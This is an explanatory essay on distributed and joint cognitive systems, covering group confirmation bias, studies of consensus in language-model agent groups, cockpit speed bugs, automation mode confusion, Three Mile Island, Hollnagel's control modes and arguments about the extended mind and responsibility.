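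In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning*, Gabriel and O'Connor use network models to show that moderate confirmation bias often improves what a group learns, although strong bias can hurt it. A somewhat stubborn member keeps testing an option that the others have abandoned, which sometimes turns out to be the best. Hutchins had similarly noticed that when members start from different beliefs and do not communicate too richly, their biases lead them to different interpretations, so the group considers more possibilities than one person would.

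### Groups of language models

Researchers have begun to repeat such studies with language models, which exchange written messages instead of numbers. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023) used instructions to give the simulated members a weak or a strong confirmation bias. The strong version told them to dismiss any information that contradicted their beliefs. According to Hemmatian and colleagues, groups without such instructions tended to converge on the accurate answer, and lasting disagreement appeared only with the added bias. In Hutchins's simulations, by contrast, the members' beliefs had no built-in pull towards the truth.

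A more direct comparison with people is less reassuring. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. In its usual form, players must decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. For each human group, Shao set up a matching group of artificial members, all running on the same DeepSeek model, and gave each member one participant's answer from before the discussion. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51 per cent ended in full agreement, compared with 85 per cent for the matching model groups in chat mode and 96 per cent in reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers.

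Shao also ran the groups with members unable to see one another's messages. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87 per cent to 31 per cent, so communication accounted for most of the agreement, much as in Hutchins's simulations. In reasoning mode, full agreement fell only from 100 to 91 per cent, probably because copies of one model tend to reason alike whatever answer they start with. Working alone for ten rounds helped the lookouts, but keeping these members apart would not make them independent.

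Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99 per cent of the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, but 74 per cent of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer, up from 12 per cent on the familiar version. The study covers only one puzzle, and Shao chose the comparison with the 45 groups after seeing the results. A second model, from the Qwen family, also produced too much agreement, though less than the first.

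Hemmatian and colleagues describe experiments on how shared conventions arise among language-model agents. The agents showed no bias when researchers tested them individually, but populations of them developed a strong common bias through repeated pairwise exchanges.

There is less evidence on groups that mix people and machines. Hemmatian and colleagues conjecture that an AI system at the centre of such a group would speed up agreement and, on hard problems, make premature consensus more likely. They suggest that a person in the same position would slow the flow of messages but might notice that something was wrong. They cite a 2017 experiment by Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis in which placing a few bots among human players in a network improved the group's coordination. However, the players in that experiment had to coordinate their choices, which is a different task from interpreting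 an ambiguous light on the horizon.

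## How a cockpit remembers its landing speeds

A team on a ship's bridge has several people who can catch a wrong number, but an airliner has only two pilots, and both are busy as it comes in to land. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins applied the method he had used on the bridge to one small task that crews perform on every approach.

An airliner's wing is shaped for fast flight. If the aircraft flies too slowly, the wing stalls, abruptly ceasing to produce enough lift. Before landing, the crew extends slats from the front edge of the wing and flaps from the back edge, which enlarge the wing and let the aircraft fly more slowly. Each setting has a minimum manoeuvring speed, which leaves a safe margin above the stall. The crew has to select the next setting before the aircraft slows below that speed, but not long before, because fast air puts a heavy load on the flaps.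 The landing itself has a reference speed, which is slow enough for the aircraft to stop on the runway and fast enough for it to climb away if the crew abandons the landing.

All these speeds depend on weight. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the speeds rise roughly with the square root of the weight. The plane gets lighter as it burns fuel, and the crew needs a new set of speeds for each landing.

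### From the card to the flap handle

Hutchins's example is the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet. One pilot flies while the other works the radio, the checklists and the aircraft's systems. Suppose the first officer is flying. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when there is time to spare, the captain reads the aircraft's weight, 121,600 pounds, from a display on the instrument panel. The cockpit has a booklet of speed cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds, and the captain opens it to the card for 122,000.

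| Wing setting | Speed on the card (knots) | Marker on the dial |
|---|---|---|
| Slats and flaps in | 227 | Yes |
| Slats out, flaps in | 177 | Yes |
| Flaps at 11° | 155 | No |
| Flaps at 15° | 152 | Yes |
| Flaps at 28° | 142 | No |
| Flaps at 40° | 137 | No |
| Landing with flaps at 28° | 132 | No |
| Landing with flaps at 40° | 128 | Yes |

The captain puts the open booklet where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot has a round airspeed dial with four small pointers, called speed bugs, on its rim, and slides them to 227, 177, 152 and 128. The first officer repeats the numbers while setting them, so the captain can hear whether they are right.

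Ten to fifteen minutes later the aircraft begins to slow. As the needle on the dial nears the first marker, at 227, the first officer calls for the slats by the name of the setting. The captain checks that the speed is suitable and moves the flap handle to the label with the same name, which extends the slats. The pilots do the same at the later markers. A printed number has become a spoken one, then a position on a dial, then the name of a setting, and finally the position of a handle. By this stage the first officer only has to see that the needle is near a marker, and neither pilot has to read a number.

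The pilots also have several chances to notice a mistake. Before landing, each compares the markers on one dial with those on the other and with the card. The card shows the weight it applies to and normally sits a few inches below the weight display, so either pilot can see whether the captain chose the wrong card. This check matters because all the other copies come from the card. If the captain had opened the booklet at 102,000 pounds, the two dials would match, but both would show a landing speed of about 117 knots (128 × √(102/122)), 11 knots too slow.

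On the final approach the pilots use a fifth marker, the orange "salmon bug", which shows their target speed. The captain must call out any deviation of more than five knots. The base of the marker covers about ten knots of the scale, so if the target is 128 knots and the needle points to any part of the base, the speed is between 123 and 133. The captain can see that there is nothing to report without doing any subtraction. An engineer who wrote the specifications for the airspeed indicator in the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the marker has this width so that it is easy to find but never hides more than one large tick on the scale. The pilots themselves found that they could also use the width to check for deviations. When the captain calls out "five knots fast", the first officer hears the deviation and can keep watching the runway and the glide path, the sloping line that the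 aircraft follows down.

### Whose memory it is

Hutchins disagrees with other researchers who had described the markers as memory aids: "Speed bugs do not help pilots remember speeds". The pilot judges whether the airspeed needle is close to a marker, instead of having to hold four numbers in mind, read the current speed from the scale and compare it with the right one. The markers don't improve the pilot's memory, just as the three-minute rule doesn't make the ship's plotter better at division. Hutchins concludes that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds. He treats the booklet as its long-term memory and the markers as its memory for one approach.

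The pilots still have to remember which flap setting goes with which marker, because the dial has no labels to show them. They must know, for example, that it is time for flaps when the needle reaches the second marker. Hutchins also suspects that reading, hearing and setting the speeds helps to fix them in the pilots' own memories, though he says he can't tell how well or for how long. If he is right, the claim that the markers do not help pilots remember is too strong. It is safer to say that a test of the pilots' recall would be a poor guide to how reliably the cockpit retains the speeds, because a pilot who had forgotten all four numbers could still call for the flaps at the right moments.

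Hutchins had observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit, held a commercial pilot's licence and used recordings of crews in simulators. He never saw a crew fail to work out and set the approach speeds. But he calls the paper a "somewhat stylized account", because he thought the detail of a real flight would overwhelm readers who do not fly. The paper is good evidence of how the procedure works. It is much weaker evidence of how much safety the extra copies and checks add, because Hutchins did not count errors or compare crews with and without the markers.

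Hutchins calls this process memory because the crew creates a representational state inside the cockpit that lasts and organises what happens later. A sceptic could accept every step of this account and still object that "memory" is only a label for some pointers on a dial. By Hutchins's standard, an alarm clock set at bedtime is also part of a memory process, and Giere, who calls a navigation team a cognitive system, would still refuse to say that the team remembers. But the word does lead to useful questions, such as how long a record lasts, who can see it and what can disturb it. A radio call may make a pilot forget a number, but it will not move a marker. This is true whatever one calls the process, and it doesn't depend on the philosophical argument that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind.

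### When a computer sets and holds the speeds

In the MD-80 procedure, each pilot can see or hear almost everything the other does. On aircraft with a flight management computer, the crew can look up the approach speeds on a screen, and the automation can fly them. This removes the risk of opening the booklet at the wrong card, but it also removes steps where someone might have noticed a mistake. Each pilot enters data through a separate small screen and keypad. Earl Wiener, who studied crews of automated airliners in the 1980s, heard captains complain that they had trouble supervising first officers' work on the computer because the other pilot's screen was hard to see.

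A change in the speed display had a similar effect. Many newer cockpits replaced the round dial with a tape, a vertical strip of numbers that moves past a fixed window. In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, a 1999 report for NASA, Hutchins points out that a dial looks different at high and low speed, even from the corner of the eye, and always shows the aircraft's full range of speeds. A tape looks much the same at any speed and usually shows only part of the range. Pilots told him they were uncomfortable with tapes but could not explain why. He argues that they had lost a quick visual judgement and had to go back to reading numbers, though he does not test this by experiment.

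Pilots also have to know which mode the automation is in. The mode determines what the automation controls and how. In one descent mode, the autopilot holds a chosen speed by raising or lowering the nose. If the pilot extends the speed brakes, which add drag, the autopilot lowers the nose to maintain speed, and the aircraft descends faster. In another mode, the autopilot keeps the aircraft on a fixed path, so the speed brakes slow the aircraft and it descends more slowly. Extra thrust also has opposite effects in the two modes. When air traffic control tells a pilot to descend faster, the pilot therefore has to know the mode before acting.

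It can be hard to tell what the automation is doing. On some aircraft, a light on the button means only that a mode is ready to engage. The engaged mode appears as an abbreviation on a different display, and its targets may be on two pages of the computer. Little in the cockpit shows whether the automation will control speed with the engines or by raising or lowering the nose.

### What experienced pilots did not know

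Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, report three studies of pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300. They first used a questionnaire to ask 887 pilots at one airline about times when the automation had surprised them, and 135 replied. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes that no pilot had commanded, which happen when the aircraft reaches a target or the automation keeps it within safe limits.

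One crew in the survey had programmed a descent from 31,000 feet, but air traffic control had told them to level off at 29,000. They did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. When the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer brought the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, and the speed rose to the maximum.

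For the second study, Sarter watched ten crews during 15 training sessions for the 737-300. The pilots learned the standard tasks quickly, but in the last sessions many had trouble with unusual situations because they had learned recipes without understanding how the parts of the system affected one another.

Sarter and Woods then designed a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around the problems they had found. Twenty pilots flew it individually, 14 of them with airline experience on the aircraft and six near the end of their training. Before take-off, they asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed, the autothrottle is still driving the engines towards full take-off power. If the pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting it, the autothrottle automatically moves them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 described a procedure that left the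 autothrottle connected. One of the four who got it right did not know why the autothrottle had to be disconnected.

Late in the flight, the researchers switched off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The only change on the main display was that some symbols disappeared, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. They had to spot missing symbols, whereas a marker in an older cockpit stays in place until someone moves it.

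The figures do not show how often such gaps cause trouble on ordinary flights. Pilots who had been surprised were probably more likely to answer the questionnaire, and the simulated flight concentrated on known weak points. The question about the abandoned take-off came before any throttle had moved, so it tested only what pilots said they would do. But the gaps were not confined to beginners, and several pilots said afterwards that they had not known they had them.

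Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested whether pilots would notice a wrong mode. They asked 12 airline pilots to fly approaches in a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. During one approach, an experimenter instead engaged the mode that holds a chosen rate of descent, and the aircraft descended too fast. Ten pilots did not notice until the aircraft was well off its path. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner on which pilots enter both kinds of target through the same display, where an angle of 2.5 degrees looks almost the same as a rate of 2,500 feet per minute.

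### A low-speed take-off in 2024

Mode confusion still occurs on newer aircraft. *Incorrect configuration involving Embraer E190, VH-UYI, near Honiara International Airport, Solomon Islands* (2025), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes a flight that left Honiara for Brisbane on 23 February 2024 with 66 passengers. The report concerns the take-off, when the crew retracts the flaps as the aircraft speeds up, the reverse of the MD-80 landing task.

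The airline's procedure required the captain to set a speed knob to manual and later switch it to automatic. On this flight the captain forgot to switch it. The manual target was 80 knots, and after the aircraft left the ground the automation raised it to 125. The target appeared in cyan instead of the magenta used for automatic mode, and neither pilot noticed. At 1,200 feet the automation changed mode and began to guide the aircraft toward the target speed. The aircraft was flying at about 144 knots, so the nose rose and the speed fell.

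The captain was watching the weather and making a radio call, and the first officer was not monitoring the speed effectively. The captain saw that the aircraft was not accelerating, blamed drag, and retracted one stage of flap at about 134 knots, although the speed for doing so was 154. The speed fell to 131 and a low-speed warning appeared. The first officer then decided to take manual control of the speed, reached for the knob and found it already in manual.

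Flight data showed that crews had also started the take-off run with the knob in manual on 112 other flights over 30 months, so the inattention of two pilots does not fully explain the mistake. The automation was not solely to blame either. The ATSB criticises the unnecessary step in the procedure and finds that crews were not carrying out the checks effectively, probably because of poor training. The aircraft's protections also kept the target speed from staying at 80 knots. As in the MD-80, a second pilot could have caught the mistake, but here the sign was the colour of a number that neither pilot had set or read aloud.

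### Designing for two pilots

Hutchins's 1999 report praises a Boeing display called the green arc, and he does not want cockpits to go back to cards and dials. Suppose a crew must descend 10,000 feet before a point 30 nautical miles ahead, and the aircraft is covering six miles a minute. In an older cockpit, a pilot works out that the aircraft will get there in five minutes and so must descend at 2,000 feet per minute. With the newer display, the pilot enters the altitude, and an arc on the map shows where the aircraft will reach it. The pilot adjusts the descent until the arc lies short of the point. The computer does the difficult calculation, and both pilots can see the result.

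The report ends with guidelines for the way information should move through a cockpit:

- Both pilots should process the same important information, but neither should have to process it twice.
- Information should reach a pilot in few steps, with as few conversions as possible.
- Differences that matter to a pilot's thinking should be visible as differences on the display.
- Automation should usually present choices in an easy form and leave the decision to the pilots.

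Hutchins also wants each pilot's actions to be noticeable to the other. In the Boeing 727, a wheel turned noisily when one pilot adjusted the aircraft's trim, so the other knew without looking. He suggests giving mode changes their own sound.

One airline applied the first guideline to altitude. The pilot who sets a new altitude says it aloud and points to the number until the other pilot reads it back from the display. Hutchins counts eight opportunities to detect an error with this procedure, up from four without it. His count comes from a diagram rather than from errors that pilots caught, and the opportunities are no more independent than the readings of a bearing taker who already expects a certain number.

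To apply the third guideline to modes, Hutchins asked pilots to judge the similarity of mode names, three at a time. Their answers grouped the modes by whether the crew or the computer had set the target, and by whether the autopilot was using the nose to hold a speed or a path. He built a prototype display in which a symbol's position shows both distinctions and its colour shows whether the mode is engaged. His UCSD project page, *Distributed Cognition in Aviation*, mentions a direct comparison with the Boeing 747-400's controls in a NASA simulator but gives no result.

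## How control-room crews and their machines keep a process under control

Hutchins traced how information moves through a cockpit, while Hollnagel and Woods asked how the people and machines in a control room keep a process under control when something disturbs it. A reactor keeps producing heat while its operators think, so a correct diagnosis helps little if it comes too late.

### From symbols to control

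Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, quote Hollnagel and Woods's 1983 definition of a cognitive system. Such a system pursues goals, manipulates symbols and draws on knowledge of the world. It can look at a problem in more than one way, and it uses what it knows about itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions. Much of this definition concerns processes inside the system.

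The definition in their 2005 book no longer mentions symbols. As Bade reports, a system is now cognitive if it learns from experience and changes what it does to reach "specific anti-entropic ends". Entropy is a measure of disorder, and an anti-entropic end is a form of order that the system maintains against disturbance, such as a reactor temperature within safe limits. An ordinary thermostat holds a temperature steady but probably doesn't qualify, because it reacts in the same way whatever happened before. A crew qualifies if it learns that a gauge tends to stick and starts checking it against another. Most living organisms, some machines and, according to Baxter, organisations also qualify.

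The later definition is easier to apply because an observer can see whether a crew keeps a temperature steady but can't see it manipulate symbols. Its requirements for calling something cognitive are also weaker. In passages that Bade cites, Hollnagel and Woods write that cognitive systems appear to have a purpose and that it is practical to describe them that way. They add that a joint system's purpose is often just that of the people in it, but that an organisation may have purposes of its own. The definition gives little support to the claim that a control room has goals that its operators lack.

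Sanderson (2017) explains in *Understanding Cognitive Work* that a joint cognitive system combines a cognitive system with at least one other, or with an object or rule that it uses. Two people form a joint cognitive system, as does one person with a tool, but a person alone does not. Baxter adds that researchers mostly study cases in which the machine takes some planning to use, behaves partly unpredictably, or runs a process that sets its own pace. A nuclear control room has all three features.

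### Where the system ends

According to Baxter, the boundary of a joint cognitive system depends on the system's purpose and the focus of the analysis. For example, an engineer who wants to improve the alarm panel at a nuclear plant can draw the boundary around the operators, the panel and the written procedures. The reactor is then the process they control, and the company that built it is part of their environment.

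An inspector who wants to know why operators at several plants keep making the same mistake has to study a larger system than an engineer who treats the control room as the whole system. The inspector's system also includes the training departments, the manufacturer and the regulator, and the process they have to control is the spread of lessons from one plant to the next.

Harris reports that Hollnagel compared the possible boundaries around an airliner to the skins of an onion, and that the analyst picks the one that suits the question. New technology can also shift the boundaries. In *Flight decks and free flight*, Hollnagel (2007) considered a plan to give pilots more freedom to choose routes, with less direction from air traffic controllers. He concluded that the plan would shift the boundaries of the joint systems in the air and on the ground, and that researchers had to understand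 this before asking how well pilots would perform.

### The control cycle and its four modes

Hollnagel's contextual control model, published in 1993, centres on a cycle that he based on the psychologist Ulric Neisser's account of perception. An event changes the crew's understanding of the situation, that understanding guides an action, and the action combines with outside disturbances to produce the next event.

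Crews go through this cycle with more or less control. Hollnagel distinguished four modes of control, which *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) summarises roughly as follows.

| Mode | Goals | Time the crew thinks it has | How it evaluates results | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | One | Too little | Barely | At random |
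| Opportunistic | One or two, in competition | Just enough | In concrete terms | By habit or association |
| Tactical | Several, within limits | Adequate | In detail | From plans and experience |
| Strategic | Several | Plenty | Thoroughly | From models and predictions |

The control mode depends mainly on how much time people believe they have. In *Testing Hollnagel’s Contextual Control Model*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues describe how a wrong action in the scrambled mode can add to the panic by using up time and leaving the goal further away. A right action brings the goal closer and makes the remaining time seem longer.

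If a tank will overflow in ten minutes, and its operators need four minutes to find the cause, two to choose a remedy and three to carry it out, they have one minute to spare. If false alarms take up two minutes, the operators have to cut something, and if they cut the diagnosis, they will probably fall back on habit. They can gain time by first halving the flow into the tank, so that the remaining space takes twice as long to fill.

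### The first hours at Three Mile Island

A presidential commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny investigated the accident at Three Mile Island. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened to let steam out, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open. When the power went off, the light went out, and the operators thought the valve had closed.

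A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Emergency pumps started about two minutes into the accident. No instrument directly showed how much water covered the core, so the operators relied on the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system that had the stuck valve at its top. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the tank. The level therefore rose while the plant was losing water. The operators had learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, because they would then lose their normal means of controlling the pressure. So within about five minutes of the start of the accident, they had sharply reduced the emergency flow.

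In Hollnagel's cycle, the event was a rising water level, the crew's understanding was that the system held too much water, and their action was to add less. The level stayed high, which seemed to confirm their understanding.

Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. At one stage, the alarm printer was running more than two and a half hours late. Eight minutes in, an operator discovered that closed valves were blocking the backup water supply to the steam generators and opened the valves. Going from one conspicuous problem to the next in this way looks like opportunistic control.

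The decision to reduce the emergency flow is harder to classify by control mode. The operators applied a rule they had learned and checked the result on an instrument, which is closer to tactical control, but the decision was the worse mistake. The modes describe how orderly a crew's work is, not whether its decisions are correct.

Time pressure also fails to explain why the relief valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. The operators could have shut a second valve in the same line, the block valve, whenever they liked. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013) take four conditions for successful control from control theory, and these fit the case better:

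- a model of the system
- observability, the ability to tell what state it is in
- controllability, the ability to change that state
- a preference function, which ranks the possible outcomes

The operators had the controls they needed, but their model of the plant was wrong and the panel did not show the valve's actual position. Their training had also made them worry too much about the pressuriser filling up. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, as it would be if steam were escaping, but they were used to high readings there because of a small leak. According to one operator's testimony, they finally closed the block valve at the suggestion of a supervisor arriving for the next shift, who had not spent two hours believing the crew's explanation. By then part of the core was out of the water and overheating.

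The commission found that the operators' actions were the main factor in turning the incident into a serious accident. It also blamed their training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to send operators clear instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident. The inspector would look for this failure, but the engineer with the alarm panel would miss it because it lies outside her boundary.

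Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, give a much older example of an inquiry that blamed a person and looked no further. In 1796 the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne dismissed his assistant for making observations that did not match his own. The astronomer Friedrich Bessel later studied the case and found systematic causes of such discrepancies.

### Putting the model to the test

Stanton and colleagues describe their study as the first independent test of the contextual control model. They had 24 teams of four people, mostly students, run a simulated gas network for about an hour. Each person balanced supply against changing demand in one area. The teams did best when they coordinated. A researcher watched the videos and assigned each minute to one of the model's modes. A second researcher coded three of the 24 videos, and their codes agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.79).

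Hollnagel had predicted that teams would usually move through the modes in order. The researchers recorded 280 changes, of which 275 were between neighbouring modes, such as tactical and opportunistic. This is weaker support than it seems, because almost anything that changes gradually will pass through the middle of a scale. The comparison between working arrangements is more informative. Teams in one room generally spent more time in tactical control and less in scrambled control than teams whose members sat apart and communicated by telephone and video, though not every comparison showed a difference.

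Woltjer and colleagues applied the model to twelve airline crews in a Boeing 747 simulator. The crews had to abandon a landing because of the wind. The autopilot then stopped following the selected heading, and a bird strike disabled one engine and damaged two more. The researchers selected nine crews from the upper and lower ends of the performance range, judged which mode each crew was in, and compared the mode with the percentage of desirable actions that industry experts had recorded the crew taking.

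Crews in higher modes generally scored higher. One crew acted at once with little evaluation, then turned back towards the runway early and left itself too little time. It scored 14 per cent for handling the engines and 13 per cent for the second approach. Another scored only 29 per cent on the engines, but then gave itself more time, planned further ahead and scored 75 per cent on the approach. Exceptions included a mainly tactical crew that scored 38 per cent on the approach and a mainly opportunistic one that scored 63 per cent.

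The researchers ran no statistical test, because neither scale was precise enough. They also chose crews from both ends of the range, which makes a pattern easier to see. They inferred each crew's mode partly from how much time it seemed to have, so the results can't show that time determines the mode. The model usefully describes what the better crews did, but this study does little to establish why they did it.

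Hollnagel and Woods's 2005 book added an extended model in which several control cycles run at once. A crew chooses a destination, monitors its route, decides to reduce speed and adjusts the throttles, and each activity sets targets for the next. Woltjer and colleagues found that struggling crews often failed to connect these activities. In a second experiment, with an Airbus A330 leaving Amsterdam, some crews became absorbed in engine trouble and nearby weather after a lightning strike. They did not discuss where to land until they were back near Amsterdam, where the weather was getting worse. Crews with higher ratings for anticipation went to Brussels, but avoiding Amsterdam was one of the items the experts rated, which partly explains the result.

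### Dividing the work between people and machines

A designer who starts from separate components naturally asks which component should do each task. Paul Fitts, a founder of human factors engineering, asked this about people and machines in 1951. His method led to lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", which designers could use to assign each task to whichever would do it better.

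Hollnagel objects to the assumption behind such lists that a machine can take over a person's task and leave everything else unchanged. He calls this the substitution principle, and it holds only if the parts do not interact. Hollnagel and Dekker cite a 1996 study by Richard Cook and Woods of operating theatres that had received a new computerised monitoring system. The system took over some of the monitoring but also gave the staff new work. Before every operation, they had to connect and label the sensors, set them to zero and arrange the display so that they could follow rapid changes in the patient's blood pressure.

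The lists are still useful despite this objection. A designer has to assign each task to a person or a machine, and a computer is better than a tired operator at scanning a thousand readings. The lists fail when the designer uses them without asking how the new arrangement changes everyone's remaining work.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what often happens to that remaining work. Hollnagel and Dekker summarise her "ironies of automation":

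- The more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes. An operator without the skill to do the job can't tell whether the automation is doing it properly, and can't take over if it fails.
- A designer who tries to eliminate the operator leaves that person with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, often without adequate support.
- A company installs automation because it is more reliable or cheaper than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working.

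Training does not remove the problem if designers hide what the machine can do. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft were involved in fatal crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Before the first crash, pilots did not know that the aircraft had software that could push its nose down. Hollnagel and Dekker point out that the software was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, so that pilots would need little extra training.

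Dekker and Woods reported a related difficulty in 1999. In their experiment, air traffic controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers worked through incidents in an imagined future system, in which aircraft would choose their own paths and controllers would step in only for exceptions. The controllers faced a double bind. If they intervened early, they added to their own workload and could hardly justify disturbing traffic that might sort itself out, but if they waited, they had to take over while the situation was getting worse. Anyone who supervises a machine and must step in when it fails may face the same choice.

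### Following the information or following the control

Distributed cognition and the theory of joint cognitive systems both take a unit of analysis larger than one person, but they trace different things within it. Hutchins would trace representational states, and at Three Mile Island he could start with the electrical command to the relief valve, which was represented by a light. When the light was off, the crew believed the valve was shut. The error arose in the step from command to light, because the light showed the command and not the valve's position.

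Hollnagel and Woods would ask what the operators were trying to keep steady, how much time they had and whether they could still recover. These questions help explain why one misleading light did so much harm. The operators were controlling the level in a tank when they needed to control the amount of water around the core.

The two approaches also treat tools differently. Hutchins denied that tools amplify a person's abilities. Bade reports that Hollnagel and Woods distinguish two relations between people and tools. In one, the tool acts as an extension of the body and amplifies what the operator can do. In the other, the tool interprets the process for the operator, who may then know only what the display shows. The valve light is an interpreting tool, and Hollnagel and Woods expect people to depend more on such tools as computers become more sophisticated.

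*A socio-technical analysis of functional properties in a joint cognitive system* combines the approaches to examine how information changes as it passes through the cockpit of a DC-9. It uses Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method, which maps how variation in one activity affects others. The paper also counts the aircraft's instruments as agents in the engineers' sense, meaning that they have functions of their own but need not have goals.

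### Objections to the boundary and the evidence

A Flight Safety Foundation (2022) concept note calls system boundaries "arbitrary" and says that analysts can set them according to what they plan to study. The joint system may therefore seem to exist only in the analyst's description. Baxter answers that the analyst must state the boundary and its purpose, so that others can check whether it leaves out something important. Doctors do much the same when they discuss the digestive and immune systems, which overlap in the gut.

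Allowing more than one boundary for a joint system is good enough for engineering, but much less satisfactory for holding the system responsible for an accident. At Three Mile Island, one boundary includes the crew and its panel, and another also includes the manufacturer that failed to pass on a warning. If both boundaries are legitimate, the theory provides no way to decide which of the two systems to blame.

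The theory is also hard to test. Sanderson explains that Woods treats people, their tools and the outside world as inseparable, so nobody can understand the work by studying each alone. An ordinary experiment, which changes one thing and holds the rest constant, may therefore miss what matters. When a prediction fails, the theory's defenders can always reply that the context was different.

Woods and Hollnagel reply that researchers should take general patterns from particular cases and then put them "into empirical jeopardy" in new situations. Sanderson gives the example of a 1991 study in which Kim Vicente built two displays for controlling a heating process, one of them based on his theory of what helps operators handle unexpected disturbances. If that display had brought no benefit, the result would have counted against the theory. Such studies test particular ideas about design, but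 not whether the joint system is the right unit of analysis, which researchers can judge only by what they learn from using it. Hollnagel has been willing to drop his own ideas, including a method he published in 1998 that used the four control modes to estimate how likely people were to make errors. Woltjer and colleagues note that he now calls it "obsolete".

Hollnagel and Dekker have recently extended this criticism to human factors as a whole. They argue that the field still treats people as unreliable machine parts and tries to reduce their variability through training, procedures, design and automation. For example, a computer accepts only the inputs its designers foresaw, so a menu forces its user to behave like a machine too. But real work always differs from what designers and managers imagine, and people adapt to the differences. In unusual situations, breaking a procedure can be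 safer than following it.

Their paper argues from examples, without new data, and may describe the field as it used to be. *State of science*, a review of research on human error, finds that human factors has moved from analysing how people interact with technology towards a view of whole systems. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) similarly complains that Hollnagel's later account of what safety engineers do bears little or no resemblance to their practice over at least 70 years.

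The simulator crews also suggest that variability does not always help. After the same bird strike, one crew gained time by improvising, while another ended up in a hurried approach. People have to adapt when a plan no longer fits, but their adaptations can make things worse, as happened when the operators at Three Mile Island turned down the cooling water.

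## From a system that thinks to a system that acts

When the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency water, they relied on a misleading panel and on training that other people had designed. Hollnagel and Woods could study all of this as one joint system without deciding who or what had cut back the water. Some philosophers and social theorists do want to decide such questions, and a few answer that the whole arrangement did it. Pieced together from several writers, the reasoning that leads there from Hutchins's fieldwork has seven steps:

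1. A crew and its instruments process information together.
2. If a process outside the head does the same job as one that would count as thinking inside it, it is thinking too.
3. So the crew and its instruments think as one system.
4. If only people and things together can perform an action, then all of them together are what performs it.
5. So the crew and its instruments act as one system.
6. Moral responsibility for an action lies with whatever performed it.
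7. So the crew and its instruments are morally responsible as one system.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a version of step 2 in 1998, but they had individual people in mind. The later steps come from *Beyond the Skin Bag* by Hanson (2009), an anthropologist at the University of Kansas. He treats distributed cognition and actor-network theory, which Latour helped to found, as two of several names for the view he starts from. He also draws on the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who distributes moral agency across people and artifacts.

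Step 4 does not mention thinking, so the claim that a crew and its instruments act does not depend on the claim that they think. By the same reasoning, a carpenter and a hammer drive a nail together, though nobody supposes that the hammer thinks. The studies of ships and cockpits therefore support the later steps less than a reader might expect.

### Otto's notebook and the navigation team

Clark and Chalmers asked where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. Their answer rests on the parity principle, which Blomberg quotes. A part of the world that helps someone with a task is part of the cognitive process, they say, if it works in a way that we would "have no hesitation in recognizing as part of the cognitive process" were it to happen in the head.

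Toon (2014), in *Friends at last?*, retells Clark and Chalmers's best-known example. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful facts in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers hold that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. On their view, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook.

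Clark and Chalmers count an object as part of a person's mind only if it is a constant in the person's life, it is directly available, and the person accepts what it provides without question. Toon applies these conditions to Hutchins's ship. The plotter's slide rule might meet them, but the bearing takers' reports do not, because the plotter can't always get the reports and sometimes doubts them. Those doubts help the team catch its mistakes, so a plotter who trusted every bearing as Otto trusts his notebook would come closer to meeting the conditions but would navigate less well.

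The parity argument also extends a mind that already exists, and Otto is still the one who believes. On the bridge, it might show that the plotter's thinking includes his chart and the bearing taker's includes his alidade, but it does not show that there is another mind containing them both.

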